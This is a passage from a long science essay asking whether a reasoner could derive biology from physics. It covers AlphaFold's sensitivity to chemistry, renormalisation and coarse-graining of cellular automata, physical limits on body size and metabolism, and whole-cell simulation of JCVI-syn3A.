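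CDK2 was in the training data, but three of the systems did much the same with an enzyme absent from that data. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. When confident, it placed the small molecule correctly in 78% of cases with the natural protein and in 42% to 52% after they had destroyed the binding site.

The drop from 78% shows that AlphaFold 3 responds to the chemistry, but far less than it should. The systems also reacted when Masters and colleagues changed the small molecule instead, blocking a sugar's hydrogen bonds one at a time. One system moved the sugar out of its pocket after the first change, and AlphaFold 3 moved it gradually. One weakness of these tests is that they rely on chemical reasoning about where the molecules should go, not on measurements of the altered proteins. The systems must also place the molecule somewhere, even if it would really drift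 away. But predictions with overlapping atoms are wrong whatever an experiment would find.

### Skill or the record of life?

Optimists see AlphaFold as a case of intelligence solving a problem that seemed to require brute force. It skips nearly all the steps of a simulation, and it learned to do so from about 100,000 proteins, a tiny fraction of those possible. In 2024 Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues reported that their own retrained copy of AlphaFold 2 still generalised well when they restricted its training structures, even when they left out nearly all examples of certain common structural elements. A better reasoner might need even fewer examples.

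Sceptics reply that evolution had already produced much of the information these predictors use. Each sequence in a family comes from an organism that survived with that version of the protein, so the databases record the results of billions of experiments on which changes leave a protein working. A reasoner with only the laws of physics has no such record. Some newer predictors, such as Meta's ESMFold, work from a single sequence, but they were trained on millions of natural sequences.

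Levinthal himself denied that proteins search at random, which weakens the brute-force part of the optimistic argument. AlphaFold shows that a network can learn a shortcut that evolution made possible by selecting proteins with funnel-shaped energy landscapes. It is still an open question whether a reasoner could find the shortcut without data from evolution. Good predictions for new, computer-designed proteins would not settle it, because the network would still have trained on natural proteins, and designers tend to choose unusually stable shapes.

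A better experiment would train a network like AlphaFold without any natural sequences or measured structures. Researchers would generate artificial chains, simulate them to find which fold and into what shapes, and train the network on the results. They would train a second copy on the same simulations plus families of natural sequences, then enter both in CASP. If the first copy did nearly as well as the second, the record of life would be useful, but calculation could replace it. If only the second did well, the sceptics would be right that the record contributes something essential. If both did badly, the simulations would be the likely problem.

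Simulating 100,000 small proteins for a millisecond each, at 100 microseconds a day, would take about 2,700 machine-years, not counting the search for artificial chains that fold. A large laboratory could do this, but the simulations would rely on a force field fitted partly to measurements. A strict version of the test would calculate the forces from quantum mechanics. Even with a learned potential as fast as UMA and only 1,000 atoms in each simulation, this would take more than 100 million years of processor time.

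## When a coarse description replaces the microscopic one

AlphaFold predicts the final shape of a protein without simulating how its atoms move as it folds. Much of science skips detail in a similar way, by using coarse-grained descriptions that have fewer variables. The temperature and pressure of a gas, for example, replace the motions of its molecules. If every level of nature has such a description, and a reasoner can find each one from the level below, then computational irreducibility among the atoms matters little. The reasoner could work up from atoms to cells to animals, dropping most of the detail at each step.

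*Mastering Uncertainty* (Sornette, 2025) takes roughly this view and calls Wolfram's message about irreducibility misleading. The molecules of air in a room move chaotically, but together they obey the simple gas law. Sornette concludes that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables. But a gas is an unusually easy case, because its molecules are nearly alike and hardly affect one another between collisions. It is much less clear that a cell or a brain has a comparable law.

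### Averaging over blocks

Physicists have a systematic way to coarse-grain some systems, called renormalisation. Leo Kadanoff suggested the basic idea for magnets in 1966, and Kenneth Wilson turned it into a general method in the 1970s. For a flat grid of spins that each point up or down, it works like this:

1. Divide the grid into blocks of three by three.
2. Replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of its nine spins point.
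3. Work out which forces between the new spins would produce the same large-scale patterns.
4. Repeat the process with the new spins.

Each round leaves a ninth as many spins and changes the numbers that describe the forces.

The calculation is exact for a single row of spins if we remove every second spin instead of taking a majority. Let *K* be the strength with which neighbours prefer to agree, divided by the typical energy of heat motion. Each pair that agrees multiplies the probability of an arrangement by e^*K*, and each pair that disagrees multiplies it by e^(−*K*). A removed spin can point either way, so we add up both possibilities. If its two neighbours agree with each other, the total is e^(2*K*) + e^(−2*K*). If they disagree, it is 2. The new strength *K*′ must give the same ratio, so

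e^(2*K*′) = (e^(2*K*) + e^(−2*K*))/2

Starting from *K* = 1, successive rounds give 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. After four rounds, each remaining spin stands for 16 of the original ones and hardly affects its neighbours. *K* shrinks like this from any starting value, so we can conclude, without following any individual spin, that a single row of such spins cannot be a permanent magnet at any temperature above absolute zero.

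In a flat grid or a solid block, the spins line up below a critical temperature. Near that temperature, only the distance from it and the strength of any outside magnetic field grow from round to round. Physicists call these two numbers relevant. The others, such as the strength of the forces between more distant spins, shrink towards fixed values, and physicists call them irrelevant.

This explains universality, in which very different materials can behave alike. As a liquid and its vapour approach their critical temperature, the difference between their densities shrinks in proportion to the temperature gap raised to the power of about 0.326. The magnetism of a solid whose spins can only point up or down shrinks with the same power as the solid approaches its own critical temperature. If the gap becomes ten times smaller, both quantities fall by a factor of about 2.1.

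However, *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014) notes that renormalisation usually works only for systems that come to look the same at every magnification, or have a related symmetry. A cell looks different at different magnifications.

### Numbers that one level passes to the next

An effective theory is accurate at one scale and needs only a few numbers from the scales below it. For example, when a fluid flows much slower than sound and at a steady temperature, the equations for its flow need only its density and its viscosity, which measures its internal friction. The flow pattern depends only on the ratio of viscosity to density. This ratio is about a fifteenth as large for water as for air, so a ball moving through water at 1 metre per second leaves the same pattern of swirls as an identical ball moving through air at 15 metres per second.

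Physicists can calculate the viscosity of a gas from the motion of its molecules. Friction arises because molecules cross from faster layers to slower ones and carry their momentum with them. The viscosity is therefore roughly one-third of the product of the density, the molecules' average speed and the distance they travel between collisions. Halving the density halves the number of molecules that cross, but each travels twice as far, so the viscosity stays the same. James Clerk Maxwell derived this surprising independence from density in 1860, and his experiments later confirmed it.

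The forces between the molecules affect the viscosity but not the form of the equations of fluid flow. In 1986 Uriel Frisch, Brosl Hasslacher and Yves Pomeau showed that identical particles that hop around a triangular grid will flow almost like a real fluid if collisions preserve their number and total momentum.

Chemists can take the proton's mass and charge as given and ignore the quarks inside it, although physicists can calculate the mass from the behavior of those quarks. A proton consists of quarks held together by particles called gluons. Its three main quarks account for only about 1% of its mass, and nearly all the rest comes from the energy of the quarks and gluons. Physicists calculate this energy by replacing space and time with a grid, sampling many possible arrangements of quarks and gluons, and repeating the calculation on finer grids to estimate the result for continuous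 space and time. In 2008 Stephan Dürr and colleagues obtained a mass of 936 million electronvolts, with an uncertainty of about 4%, compared with a measured value of 938. They needed the measured masses of three other particles to set the quark masses and the overall scale.

An effective theory can still be hard to use. The equations for fluids contain only a few parameters, but their solutions include turbulence and chaotic weather.

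### Why a few numbers are enough

In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Machta, Chachra and colleagues examined why so few numbers matter at large scales. In one of their models, particles hop along a line, and seven numbers describe how likely a particle is to stay where it is or hop up to three places left or right. The researchers calculated how precisely someone could infer these numbers from where the particles end up.

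After one hop, all seven numbers are equally easy to measure. After several hops, the three easiest combinations to measure are the rate at which the total number of particles changes, the particles' average drift and the rate at which they spread. The others rapidly become harder to detect.

For example, suppose one kind of particle hops one place at every step, while another stays put three-quarters of the time and otherwise hops two places. Both are equally likely to hop left or right, and they have the same average drift and rate of spreading. After one step, the chance of finding the particle where it began is zero for the first kind and 75% for the second. After 100 steps, the chances are 7.96% and 7.99%.

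Machta and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model of a flat magnet with 13 adjustable parameters. When they observed only a scattered subset of the spins, the effects of temperature and the external magnetic field remained easy to detect, while those of the other parameters faded. Models from other sciences, including one of signalling inside cells, also depend strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the rest. In some of these models, measuring the least important combination would take around ten billion times as much data as measuring the most important one.

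This helps anyone calculating from the microscopic laws, since errors in most of the microscopic numbers will not matter. But Machta and colleagues add that many sciences lack a clear gap between the scale of the parts and the scale of the observations, and that nobody can simplify those sciences' models in the systematic way that works in physics.

*Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes this compression of a model's parameters from compression of its states, in which a coarse description of a system's current state is enough to predict its future. Someone trying to predict an irreducible process mainly needs compression of states. Rule 30, for example, has no adjustable parameters to simplify, so all the work is in computing its cells step by step.

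### A search through 256 automata

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, looked for compression of states in all 256 elementary cellular automata, the rows of black and white cells that Wolfram studied. They grouped the cells into blocks of *N*, merged each block into a single coarse cell, and looked for a new rule that the coarse cells would obey. The condition for success is

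*P*(*f*ᴺ(*a*)) = *g*(*P*(*a*))

Here *a* is a row of cells, *f*ᴺ means running the old rule for *N* steps, *P* merges the blocks, and *g* is one step of the new rule. For every starting row, running the old rule for *N* steps and then merging must give exactly the same result as merging first and then running the new rule for one step. If two rows look the same after merging but their merged results differ after *N* steps of the old rule, that way of merging fails.

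Their best example uses Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes black under Rule 146 if it and its two neighbours are 111, 100 or 001, where 1 is black. Israeli and Goldenfeld took blocks of three and made the coarse cell black only if all three cells were black. The coarse cells then obey Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. One step of Rule 128 corresponds to three steps of Rule 146:

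| Step of Rule 146 | Cells, in blocks of three | Coarse cells |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 0 | 000 111 111 111 000 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 001 011 111 110 100 | |
| 2 | 010 001 111 100 010 | |
| 3 | 101 010 111 010 101 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

We can check that this always works. Suppose three neighbouring cells are all black. Each overlapping group of three among the five cells above them, one step earlier, must be 111, 100 or 001. If the first group is 100, the second must be 001, and the third must begin with 01. If the first group is 001, the second must begin with 01. No allowed group begins with 01, so the first group must be 111, and the others must then be 111 too. Three black cells in a row can therefore come only from five, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. A block is solid black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were solid black at the start, which is Rule 128.

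Rule 128 has an easy shortcut, because a coarse cell is black after *t* steps only if it and the *t* coarse cells on each side were all black at the start. We can therefore tell at once whether a solid black patch will survive a million steps of Rule 146. But the coarse description omits almost everything else. If the starting colours are random, the chance that a given block is solid black after 30 steps of Rule 146 is 1 in 2⁶³, so the coarse rule nearly always predicts only that the block won't be solid black, without describing the pattern it will contain.

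Israeli and Goldenfeld found a valid coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. They failed on 16: Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour reversals. They could not tell whether the obstacle was limited computing power or something deeper. The number of ways to merge blocks into two colours grows from 14 for blocks of two cells to 65,534 for blocks of four and more than four billion for blocks of five. They tested every option only for blocks of up to four cells, though they also used a different search that allowed more colours.

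Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced Rule 110 to Rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step, but the reduction predicts very little about Rule 110. Rule 110 is universal, so it can imitate any computer, and they regarded it as the only elementary rule proved to be irreducible. They grouped its cells into blocks of five and made the coarse cell black only for the pattern 01010. Rule 110 can never produce that pattern, so the pattern can appear only in the starting row. The coarse rule therefore predicts only that 01010 will not come back, which they called trivial. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that Rule 110 becomes a much simpler, predictable system, but does not mention how little the coarse rule predicts.

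In a longer study, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example, a universal automaton with 14 colours that Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik had designed. Pairs of its cells merge into coarse cells, each with one of four colours that never changes, and these show three kinds of lasting structure in the original. However, Albert and Culik had specified only part of the rule, and the result depends on how Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in the rest.

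In the same study, Israeli and Goldenfeld suggest that almost every rule has some valid coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. The rule for blocks of four cells needs a table of 16,384 bits, but the 8 bits of the original rule determine all of it, so the table has a lot of regularity that a coarse-graining can use. They supported this with numerical experiments but did not prove it. Some of the experiments counted coarse descriptions that were as uninformative as the one for Rule 110. Even if a simple coarse description nearly always exists, it may not answer the question someone wants to ask.

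### When the higher level is enough

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives more general conditions under which a higher-level description can replace the lower-level one. The paper compares such a higher level to software, since a program that adds two numbers gives the same result whatever the individual electrons in the computer are doing.

One of their examples is a gas of *n* molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. If *z* molecules are in the left chamber, that number falls by one with probability *qz*/*n*. Knowing which molecules they are does not improve the prediction. With 40 molecules there are about a trillion possible arrangements, but only 41 possible values of *z*.

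Rosas and colleagues call a higher level informationally closed if lower-level details would not improve predictions about it. They call it causally closed if someone could control its future by setting only the higher-level variables, and they prove that the two conditions are equivalent. A third condition, computational closure, is weaker. They group a system's possible histories into classes that lead to the same forecasts. A higher level is computationally closed if its classes are mergers of lower-level classes, so that its theory is a simplified version of the theory below. McKenzie says it is not clear to him how these conditions relate to the idea that emergent properties are new.

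Whether a level is closed depends on how its parts behave. If half of the 40 molecules move more readily than the others, the total number on the left is no longer enough for a forecast. A forecaster must count the two kinds separately, which gives 441 possible states instead of 41. If every molecule moved at its own rate, the forecaster would have to track each one.

Rosas and colleagues also study the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that stores patterns in the strengths of the connections between its model neurons. The network's next state depends only on how closely its current activity resembles each stored pattern, so for a network of 1,000 neurons with five stored patterns, five numbers are enough, one for each pattern. Of their examples, this is the most encouraging for describing minds without tracking neurons, but designers build these networks around the patterns. Nobody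 has shown that real brains have such a simple higher-level description, and Rosas and colleagues say their tests are difficult to apply to data from large systems.

### Finding the right variables

Even when each step of coarse-graining works, it may be impossible to predict where the process ends. *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows* (Watson, Onorati and Cubitt, 2021) applies renormalisation to the family of imaginary materials for which no general method can tell whether there is a spectral gap. A computer can carry out every round efficiently, and every material ends up in one of two final forms, one with a gap and one without, but no general method can determine which. Two materials with almost identical starting numbers can stay close together for an enormous number of rounds and then suddenly separate.

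This limits prediction more than chaos does, because knowing the starting numbers exactly does not help. But like the earlier result about the spectral gap, it applies only to infinite grids of specially designed particles, and anyone can still run any given number of rounds.

A more practical problem is that nobody has a general method for finding the right variables. A system with five states has 52 possible groupings, one with ten has 115,975, and one with 20 has more than 50 trillion. Rosas and colleagues point out that some algorithms can find groupings without checking them all. But these algorithms need a table of the probabilities of every change from one state to another, and for the 40-molecule gas that table would have a trillion rows.

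Israeli and Goldenfeld remark that physicists usually choose how to average by intuition and what they already understand about the system. People found most coarse variables by observing the phenomenon itself. Engineers and physicists measured pressure and viscosity, and wrote down the equations of fluid flow, before scientists agreed that molecules existed. In the 1860s, Gregor Mendel counted pea plants and worked out that they inherit separate units, now called genes, long before anyone knew what DNA did.

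A reasoner could look at a simulated phenomenon instead of a real one. A simulation of a few thousand molecules is enough to show a fluid flowing, and a superintelligence would notice that the average velocity changes smoothly. This works wherever a small, short simulation shows the behaviour in question, but not for behaviour that appears only after millions of generations of living things.

### Natural selection and its missing numbers

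Natural selection is an effective theory in much the same sense as the theory of fluids. Its variables are the frequencies of different versions of a gene. Its parameters, which come from a lower-level description, are the fitnesses of those versions, meaning how many descendants their carriers leave on average.

But physicists can calculate the viscosity of a gas from its molecules and temperature, whereas the fitness of a gene depends on almost everything around it. The sickle-cell version of a haemoglobin gene differs from the usual one by a single letter of DNA. People with two copies have a serious disease, while people with one copy are partly protected from severe malaria. Let their fitness be 1, and let it be 1 − *s* for people with no copies and 1 − *t* for people with two. If *q* is the frequency of the sickle-cell version and people have children with partners at random, the average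 fitness of the usual version is 1 − (1 − *q*)*s*, because that is how often it pairs with another usual version. The average for the sickle-cell version is 1 − *qt*. The frequencies stop changing when these are equal, which gives

*q* = *s*/(*s* + *t*)

If malaria reduces fitness by 10% and the disease by 90%, the sickle-cell version settles at a frequency of 10%. Where there is no malaria, *s* is zero and it gradually disappears, although the gene, the protein and the laws of physics are the same. Calculating *s* from physics would require knowing how the altered protein changes a blood cell, how the parasite lives inside that cell, and how many infected mosquitoes live nearby. Biologists instead estimate fitness by counting survivors and offspring.

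Some conclusions do not require exact values. Hamilton's rule for helping relatives depends only on which of two quantities is larger, and the formula for *q* shows that both versions of the gene persist whenever *s* and *t* are positive. But the frequencies of existing genes do not form a closed level in Rosas and colleagues' sense, because a forecaster who could follow the molecules of DNA would predict new mutations better than one who knew only the frequencies.

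## What physics fixes about any organism

A biologist has to know about malaria and mosquitoes to calculate how common the sickle-cell gene will become. Other facts about living things depend much less on history. Whatever frozen accidents have shaped life on a planet, a creature that uses oxygen must get it to its cells, and a creature on land must hold up its own weight. A reasoner who had never seen an animal could work out such limits. The dispute is over how much of an animal these limits determine.

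### How far oxygen can travel

Collisions move a molecule in water at random. After 100 steps in random directions, it is typically about ten step lengths from where it began, because most of the steps cancel. Going twice as far therefore takes four times as long. The time to diffuse a distance *x* along a line is roughly *t* = *x*²/(2*D*), where *D* measures how fast the substance spreads. For oxygen in living tissue, *D* is roughly 10⁻⁹ square metres per second.

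| Distance | Time for oxygen to diffuse |
|---|---|
| 10 micrometres (a typical cell) | 0.05 seconds |
| 1 millimetre | 8 minutes |
| 1 centimetre | 14 hours |
| 1 metre | 16 years |

In pure water at 25 °C oxygen spreads about 2.4 times as fast, which does little to help a large animal.

Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems*, estimate how far oxygen diffuses before an organism uses it up. Water in contact with air holds at most about 250 micromoles of oxygen per litre, and an average organism consumes about 9 micromoles per litre of its body each second. At that rate the oxygen lasts 29 seconds, long enough to diffuse about a quarter of a millimetre. An animal much thicker than that needs some other way to move oxygen through its body.

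A reasoner could calculate the diffusion rate from the motion of molecules, but the consumption rate here is a measured average. Ilker and colleagues also calculate limits on the consumption rate, based on how fast cells use up ATP, their energy carrier. If a cell replaced only the ATP that breaks down by itself, it would use about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ watts per gram. If every enzyme that uses ATP worked as fast as the fastest known motor protein, the cell would use 33 watts per gram, more than 20 billion times as much. Real organisms at rest average about 0.004 watts per gram, and 86% of those surveyed, from bacteria to an orca, are within a factor of ten of that. The limits do not explain why most organisms fall in this narrow range.

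Organisms also get round the diffusion limit in several ways. Flatworms stay thin, vertebrates pump blood, and insects carry air to their tissues through branching tubes called tracheae. *Diffusion and physical constraints limit oxidative capacity, capillary supply and size* describes different solutions even within muscle, with flattened fibres in the European anchovy and blood vessels inside the very large fibres of the blue crab.

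### Strength, weight and flight

In *On Being the Right Size*, an essay in the March 1926 issue of Harper's, the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a giant sixty feet tall with the proportions of a man. The giant is ten times as tall, wide and thick as a man, so he weighs a thousand times as much. His bones have only a hundred times the cross-section, so each square inch of bone carries ten times the load. A human thigh bone breaks under about ten times a person's weight, so the giant would break his thighs at every step.

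A larger animal therefore needs a different shape. Haldane pointed out that a gazelle could grow large by developing short, thick legs like a rhinoceros, or by compressing its body and stretching out its legs obliquely like a giraffe. Both designs work, and bone strength does not favour either.

Haldane made a similar argument about flight. The minimum speed that keeps a flying machine in the air grows as the square root of its length. A machine four times as long must fly twice as fast, and it weighs 64 times as much, so it needs 128 times the power. He concluded that birds soon reach a limit, and that without it eagles might be as large as tigers. But palaeontologists estimate that the largest pterosaurs, flying reptiles that died out 66 million years ago, weighed 200 kilograms or more, about as much as a tiger. The scaling law is correct, but the size limit it sets on flight depends on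 how the animal is built.

### The noise in a sense of smell

A bacterium that swims towards food has to measure how much of a chemical surrounds it. In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell showed that this amounts to counting molecules that arrive by diffusion (Aquino, Wingreen and Endres, 2015, *Know the Single-Receptor Sensing Limit?*). Arrivals are random, so a count of *N* molecules is typically off by about √*N*. An accuracy of 1% requires a count of about 10,000.

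The resulting fractional error is 1/√(*Drct*), where *r* is the radius of the detector, *c* the concentration and *t* the time spent measuring. *Functional and evolutionary aspects of chemoreceptors* applies this formula to a chemical at one micromole per litre. A cell with a radius of one micrometre needs about 17 milliseconds to reach 1% accuracy (the article gives 10), and a single receptor with a radius of one nanometre needs 17 seconds. No cell could do better with the same detector, so a reasoner could safely expect small creatures to spread receptors over their surface or measure for longer.

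Berg, Purcell and others also argued that real bacteria come close to this limit, and biophysicists widely accepted it. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, tested this claim by tracking swimming *E. coli* and measuring the activity of the enzyme that relays the signal from the receptors inside single cells, at three background concentrations of the amino acid aspartate. In shallow gradients, the cells obtained only about a hundredth of the information that the arriving molecules carried, because of noise in their own signalling. Calculating the physical limit and assuming that evolution had reached it would therefore have overestimated the information by a factor of about 100.

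### Body size from the constants of nature

Some physicists have tried to calculate the size of an animal from nothing but constants such as the charge of the electron. Press (1980), in *Man's size in terms of fundamental constants*, assumed that human beings consist of complicated molecules, breathe an atmosphere that has lost its original hydrogen, and are as large as they can be without breaking when they fall over. His calculation goes as follows:

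1. Quantum mechanics gives the size of an atom. With one proton in each atom-sized cube, matter has a density of about 1.4 grams per cubic centimetre.
2. Complicated molecules have weak bonds. Press took their strength as 0.003 of the energy that binds a hydrogen atom. Life needs a temperature at which such bonds mostly hold but can still change, which comes to about 470 kelvin.
3. At that temperature, the planet's gravity must be just too weak to keep hydrogen. This gives a radius of about 6,500 km, close to the Earth's 6,400, though the mass comes out some 15 times too small.
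4. The energy of a fall is weight times height, so it grows as the fourth power of a creature's size. The energy needed to snap the creature along one layer of atoms grows only as the square. The two are equal at a height of 2.6 centimetres.

The answer is about 100 times too small. Press blamed the last step, which treats a person as brittle. Long molecules spread the stress through a much greater volume, so a body withstands at least 10,000 times the energy he had assumed. He inferred this figure from the fact that people break after a fall of about three metres, and acknowledged that this required information beyond his three assumptions.

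Page (2007), in *The Height of a Giraffe*, derived a height limit from running instead of falling. He used an idea from a 1983 paper by Press and Alan Lightman, that an animal can work only as hard as it can shed heat. The rate at which it can lose heat is proportional to its height *h*. A runner must renew its kinetic energy at every stride, and its legs swing like pendulums, which sets a minimum speed of about √(*gh*), where *g* is the strength of gravity. The power needed for running then grows as *h*³·⁵, so an animal above a certain height, 2.4 metres by Page's formula, will overheat when it runs.

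He then dropped a factor of 0.69, because he had already ignored many others of that size, and obtained 3.6 metres. He remarked that this "works even better empirically", since giraffes are taller still. Some intermediate results are much worse. The same approximations give living things a temperature of 7,369 kelvin, hotter than the surface of the Sun, and the tallest runner a mass at least 14 times that of the largest elephant.

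Page also reports an attempt by the physicist Brandon Carter, who asked what difference in height an organism's internal pressures could support.

| Condition | Calculated size |
|---|---|
| Does not break when it falls (Press) | 2.6 centimetres |
| Does not overheat when it runs (Page) | 2.4 or 3.6 metres |
| Can support its own height (Carter) | 3,200 metres |

All three estimates use the same kinds of constants, yet the largest is more than 100,000 times the smallest. The choice of condition matters far more than the constants. Even so, the estimates span only about five of the roughly 17 powers of ten between the size of an atom and that of a planet. A reasoner could rule out land animals the size of a bacterium's flagellum or a continent, but Press notes that this kind of argument cannot even distinguish a human being from an elephant.

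### Metabolic rate and body mass

One ambitious attempt to derive a law of biology from physics concerns how much energy an animal uses at rest. In 1932 the physiologist Max Kleiber compared 13 measurements, from a dove to a steer, and found that metabolic rate grew as body mass to the power 0.74. He later rounded this to 3/4, partly because that was easy to calculate on a slide rule. An older theory predicted 2/3, because an animal loses heat through its surface. If one animal is 10,000 times as heavy as another, an exponent of 3/4 gives it 1,000 times the metabolic rate, while 2/3 gives it 464 times.

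In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist published an explanation for the 3/4 exponent based on how blood vessels branch. Suppose each vessel splits into eight smaller ones.

- The smallest vessels, the capillaries, have the same size and flow in every animal, so metabolic rate is proportional to the number of capillaries.
- The network has to reach the whole body. The eight branches together serve the same volume as the vessel they came from, so each is half as long.
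- The heart wastes least energy on pulsing blood if the total cross-section stays the same at each split. Each level of vessels therefore holds twice as much blood as the level below it.
- Adding one level to the network multiplies the number of capillaries by 8 and the volume of blood by about 16.
- Blood volume is proportional to body mass. An animal 16 times as heavy therefore has 8 times the metabolic rate, and 8 is 16 to the power 3/4.

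The argument needs no details of any animal's ancestry, but it relies on measurement. *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law* (2026), a new derivation of the same exponent, treats the proportion between blood and body mass as an observed fact and argues that the body regulates its blood volume independently of the shape of the network.

The data are less tidy than the model. Ilker and colleagues give these exponents, along with how much of the variation in metabolic rate per gram each fit explains:

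| Group | Exponent | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.66 | 84% |
| Mammals | 0.73 | 79% |
| Cold-blooded animals | 0.80 | 42% |
| Single-celled organisms with a nucleus | 0.86 | 15% |
| Bacteria and similar cells | 1.11 | 3% |

Metabolic rate scales with mass to a power of about 1 when organisms of all sizes are taken together. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) quotes an analysis of 127 measured exponents that found "no single true allometric exponent" for this relationship.

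Even for mammals, the group it fits best, the model wrongly predicts how the exponent changes with body size. Blood flows smoothly in small vessels, which changes the best rule for branching, so the full model gives a higher exponent for small animals than for large ones. Measurements show the reverse, with an exponent of about 0.66 for mammals under 10 kilograms. *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* (2018) fits 637 mammals with a different formula, the sum of a term proportional to mass and another proportional to surface area. Ilker and colleagues object to the physical interpretation of this formula, because experiments measure all the heat an animal gives off, not the energy it takes in.

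Planarian flatworms are perhaps the most awkward case, because their metabolic rate follows the 3/4 law almost exactly as they grow and shrink with their food supply, but they have no blood vessels. Larger worms store more fat and sugar, which makes their cells heavier without making them use much more energy. The same exponent can evidently arise for different reasons, so matching it is weak evidence for any one explanation. A reasoner without data could be fairly confident that large mammals use less energy per gram than small ones, but not about the exact exponent.

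### Did the answer come first?

In *The Equations of Life* (2018), the astrobiologist Charles Cockell argues that physical principles limit evolution so tightly that life on other planets would have much in common with life on Earth. The arguments about bones, oxygen and blood vessels seem to support him, but the people who made them already knew what animals are like. Haldane knew how thick insects are, and Kleiber had measured the exponent 65 years before anyone derived it from blood vessels. Page knew the height of a giraffe when he dropped the factor of 0.69. When he replaced the measured constants with values from a purely theoretical argument, the same formula gave 125 metres.

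Experimenters can test such an explanation by checking whether the proposed limit really stops the organism, as biologists recently have for insects. Haldane argued that oxygen diffuses too slowly through the finest tracheae for insects to grow much thicker than half an inch. Fossils seemed to support this, because giant dragonfly-like insects lived about 300 million years ago, when the air contained more oxygen. Harrison, Kaiser and VandenBrooks (2010), in *Atmospheric oxygen level and the evolution of insect body size*, took this as support for the idea that oxygen played a role, but noted that there are few insect fossils.

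According to Wits University, the theory rested on an assumption that researchers had rarely tested directly. Stellenbosch University's *Insect body size is not constrained by atmospheric oxygen* (2026) reports that a team led from the University of Pretoria and Adelaide University therefore measured the finest air tubes in the flight muscles of more than 40 species, whose sizes differed by a factor of more than 10,000. In most species the tubes filled 1% or less of the muscle, according to Nautilus' *What happened to the ancient bug giants of 300 million years ago*, so a larger insect would have had plenty of room for more. Diffusion is as slow as Haldane supposed, but it now looks doubtful that this limits the size of insects. As with *E. coli*, a real physical limit plausibly matched what is seen in nature, and for decades people were convinced that the limit explained it.

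Checking explanations one at a time does not show whether someone could have produced them without already knowing the answers. A stricter test would use a simulated world. Programmers could set its gravity, air and strength of materials at random, then ask physicists or an AI to predict the size, speed and energy use of its creatures before simulating evolution there. If the predictions were usually within a factor of ten, hindsight could not explain their success. If they differed as widely as the three estimates of body size, the sceptics would have a strong case. But the programmers might build in the answers when they decided what the creatures could be made of. Life on another planet, if found, would be a better test.

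### What the limits leave open

A reasoner that could derive all these limits without hindsight would still know little about the inhabitants of any planet. Limits on strength and diffusion allow six legs as easily as four. Haldane noted that an eye cannot form an image finer than the wavelength of light, but that limit does not determine whether an animal hunts by sight. Bats and dolphins find their prey mainly by echoes, and some fish by electric fields.

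Lifespan is harder to derive from physics than size. Press tried to calculate a characteristic time for human life by comparing the energy in the body's chemical bonds with the sunlight that falls on it. He got about 14 hours but put little trust in the figure, because doubling his assumed bond strength would cut it by a factor of almost seven. *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory* reports that lifespan grows roughly as body mass to the power 1/4, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy lives about ten times as long. Individual species depart widely from this trend. A house mouse rarely lives beyond three or four years, while Brandt's bat, which weighs less than half as much, can live for more than 40.

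The limits constrain behaviour even less. Chimpanzees and orangutans are roughly similar in size, breathe the same air and live under the same gravity, yet chimpanzees live in large groups and adult orangutans spend most of their time alone. The physics of sound restricts the pitch of an animal's calls, but it does not imply that any animal will have grammar.

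## From cells to evolution to human minds

Physical limits narrow down what an organism can be like. To derive humans, a reasoner would also have to figure out how a cell works, how cells evolve over billions of years, and how a brain produces behaviour. Researchers have simulated or estimated parts of each step, so we can examine what inputs they used and how much computing they needed.

### A whole bacterium on two graphics processors

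The simplest organism that anyone has simulated as a whole is JCVI-syn3A. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made it by removing genes that a natural bacterium does not need in the laboratory. It has 493 genes on one chromosome of 543,000 base pairs, measures about 400 nanometres across, and divides roughly every 100 minutes.

Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, modelled the cell as 7,765 kinds of molecule taking part in more than 7,200 reactions. The model uses differential equations for plentiful molecules, such as glucose, which the cell absorbs at about 15,000 molecules a second. It uses random numbers for rare events, such as copying a gene or breaking down an RNA molecule. For example, an RNA molecule with a half-life of two minutes has a 0.6% chance of breaking down in any given second.

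One version of the model treats the cell as a well-stirred mixture. Another tracks the position of each large molecule, which takes far more computing. In 2022 the team could run the second version for only the first 20 minutes of the cell's life. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, extended it to the whole cell cycle, including division. The Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) reports that simulating 50 cells took 15,000 hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time.

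| Model | Time simulated | Cells | Computing per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, well stirred | whole cycle | 207 | ordinary processors |
| 2022, with positions | 20 minutes | 8 | 8 to 10 GPU-hours |
| 2026, with positions | 105 minutes | 50 | about 300 GPU-hours |

Each 2026 run took four to six days on two GPUs, so the simulation was 55 to 80 times slower than the cell itself. An atom-by-atom run would be far slower. A sphere of water 400 nanometres wide contains about 3 billion atoms, and 105 minutes contain 6 × 10¹⁸ femtoseconds. At the speed of the learned potential UMA, one GPU would need almost 30 million billion years to simulate this. The cell model needs about 10¹⁸ times less computing.

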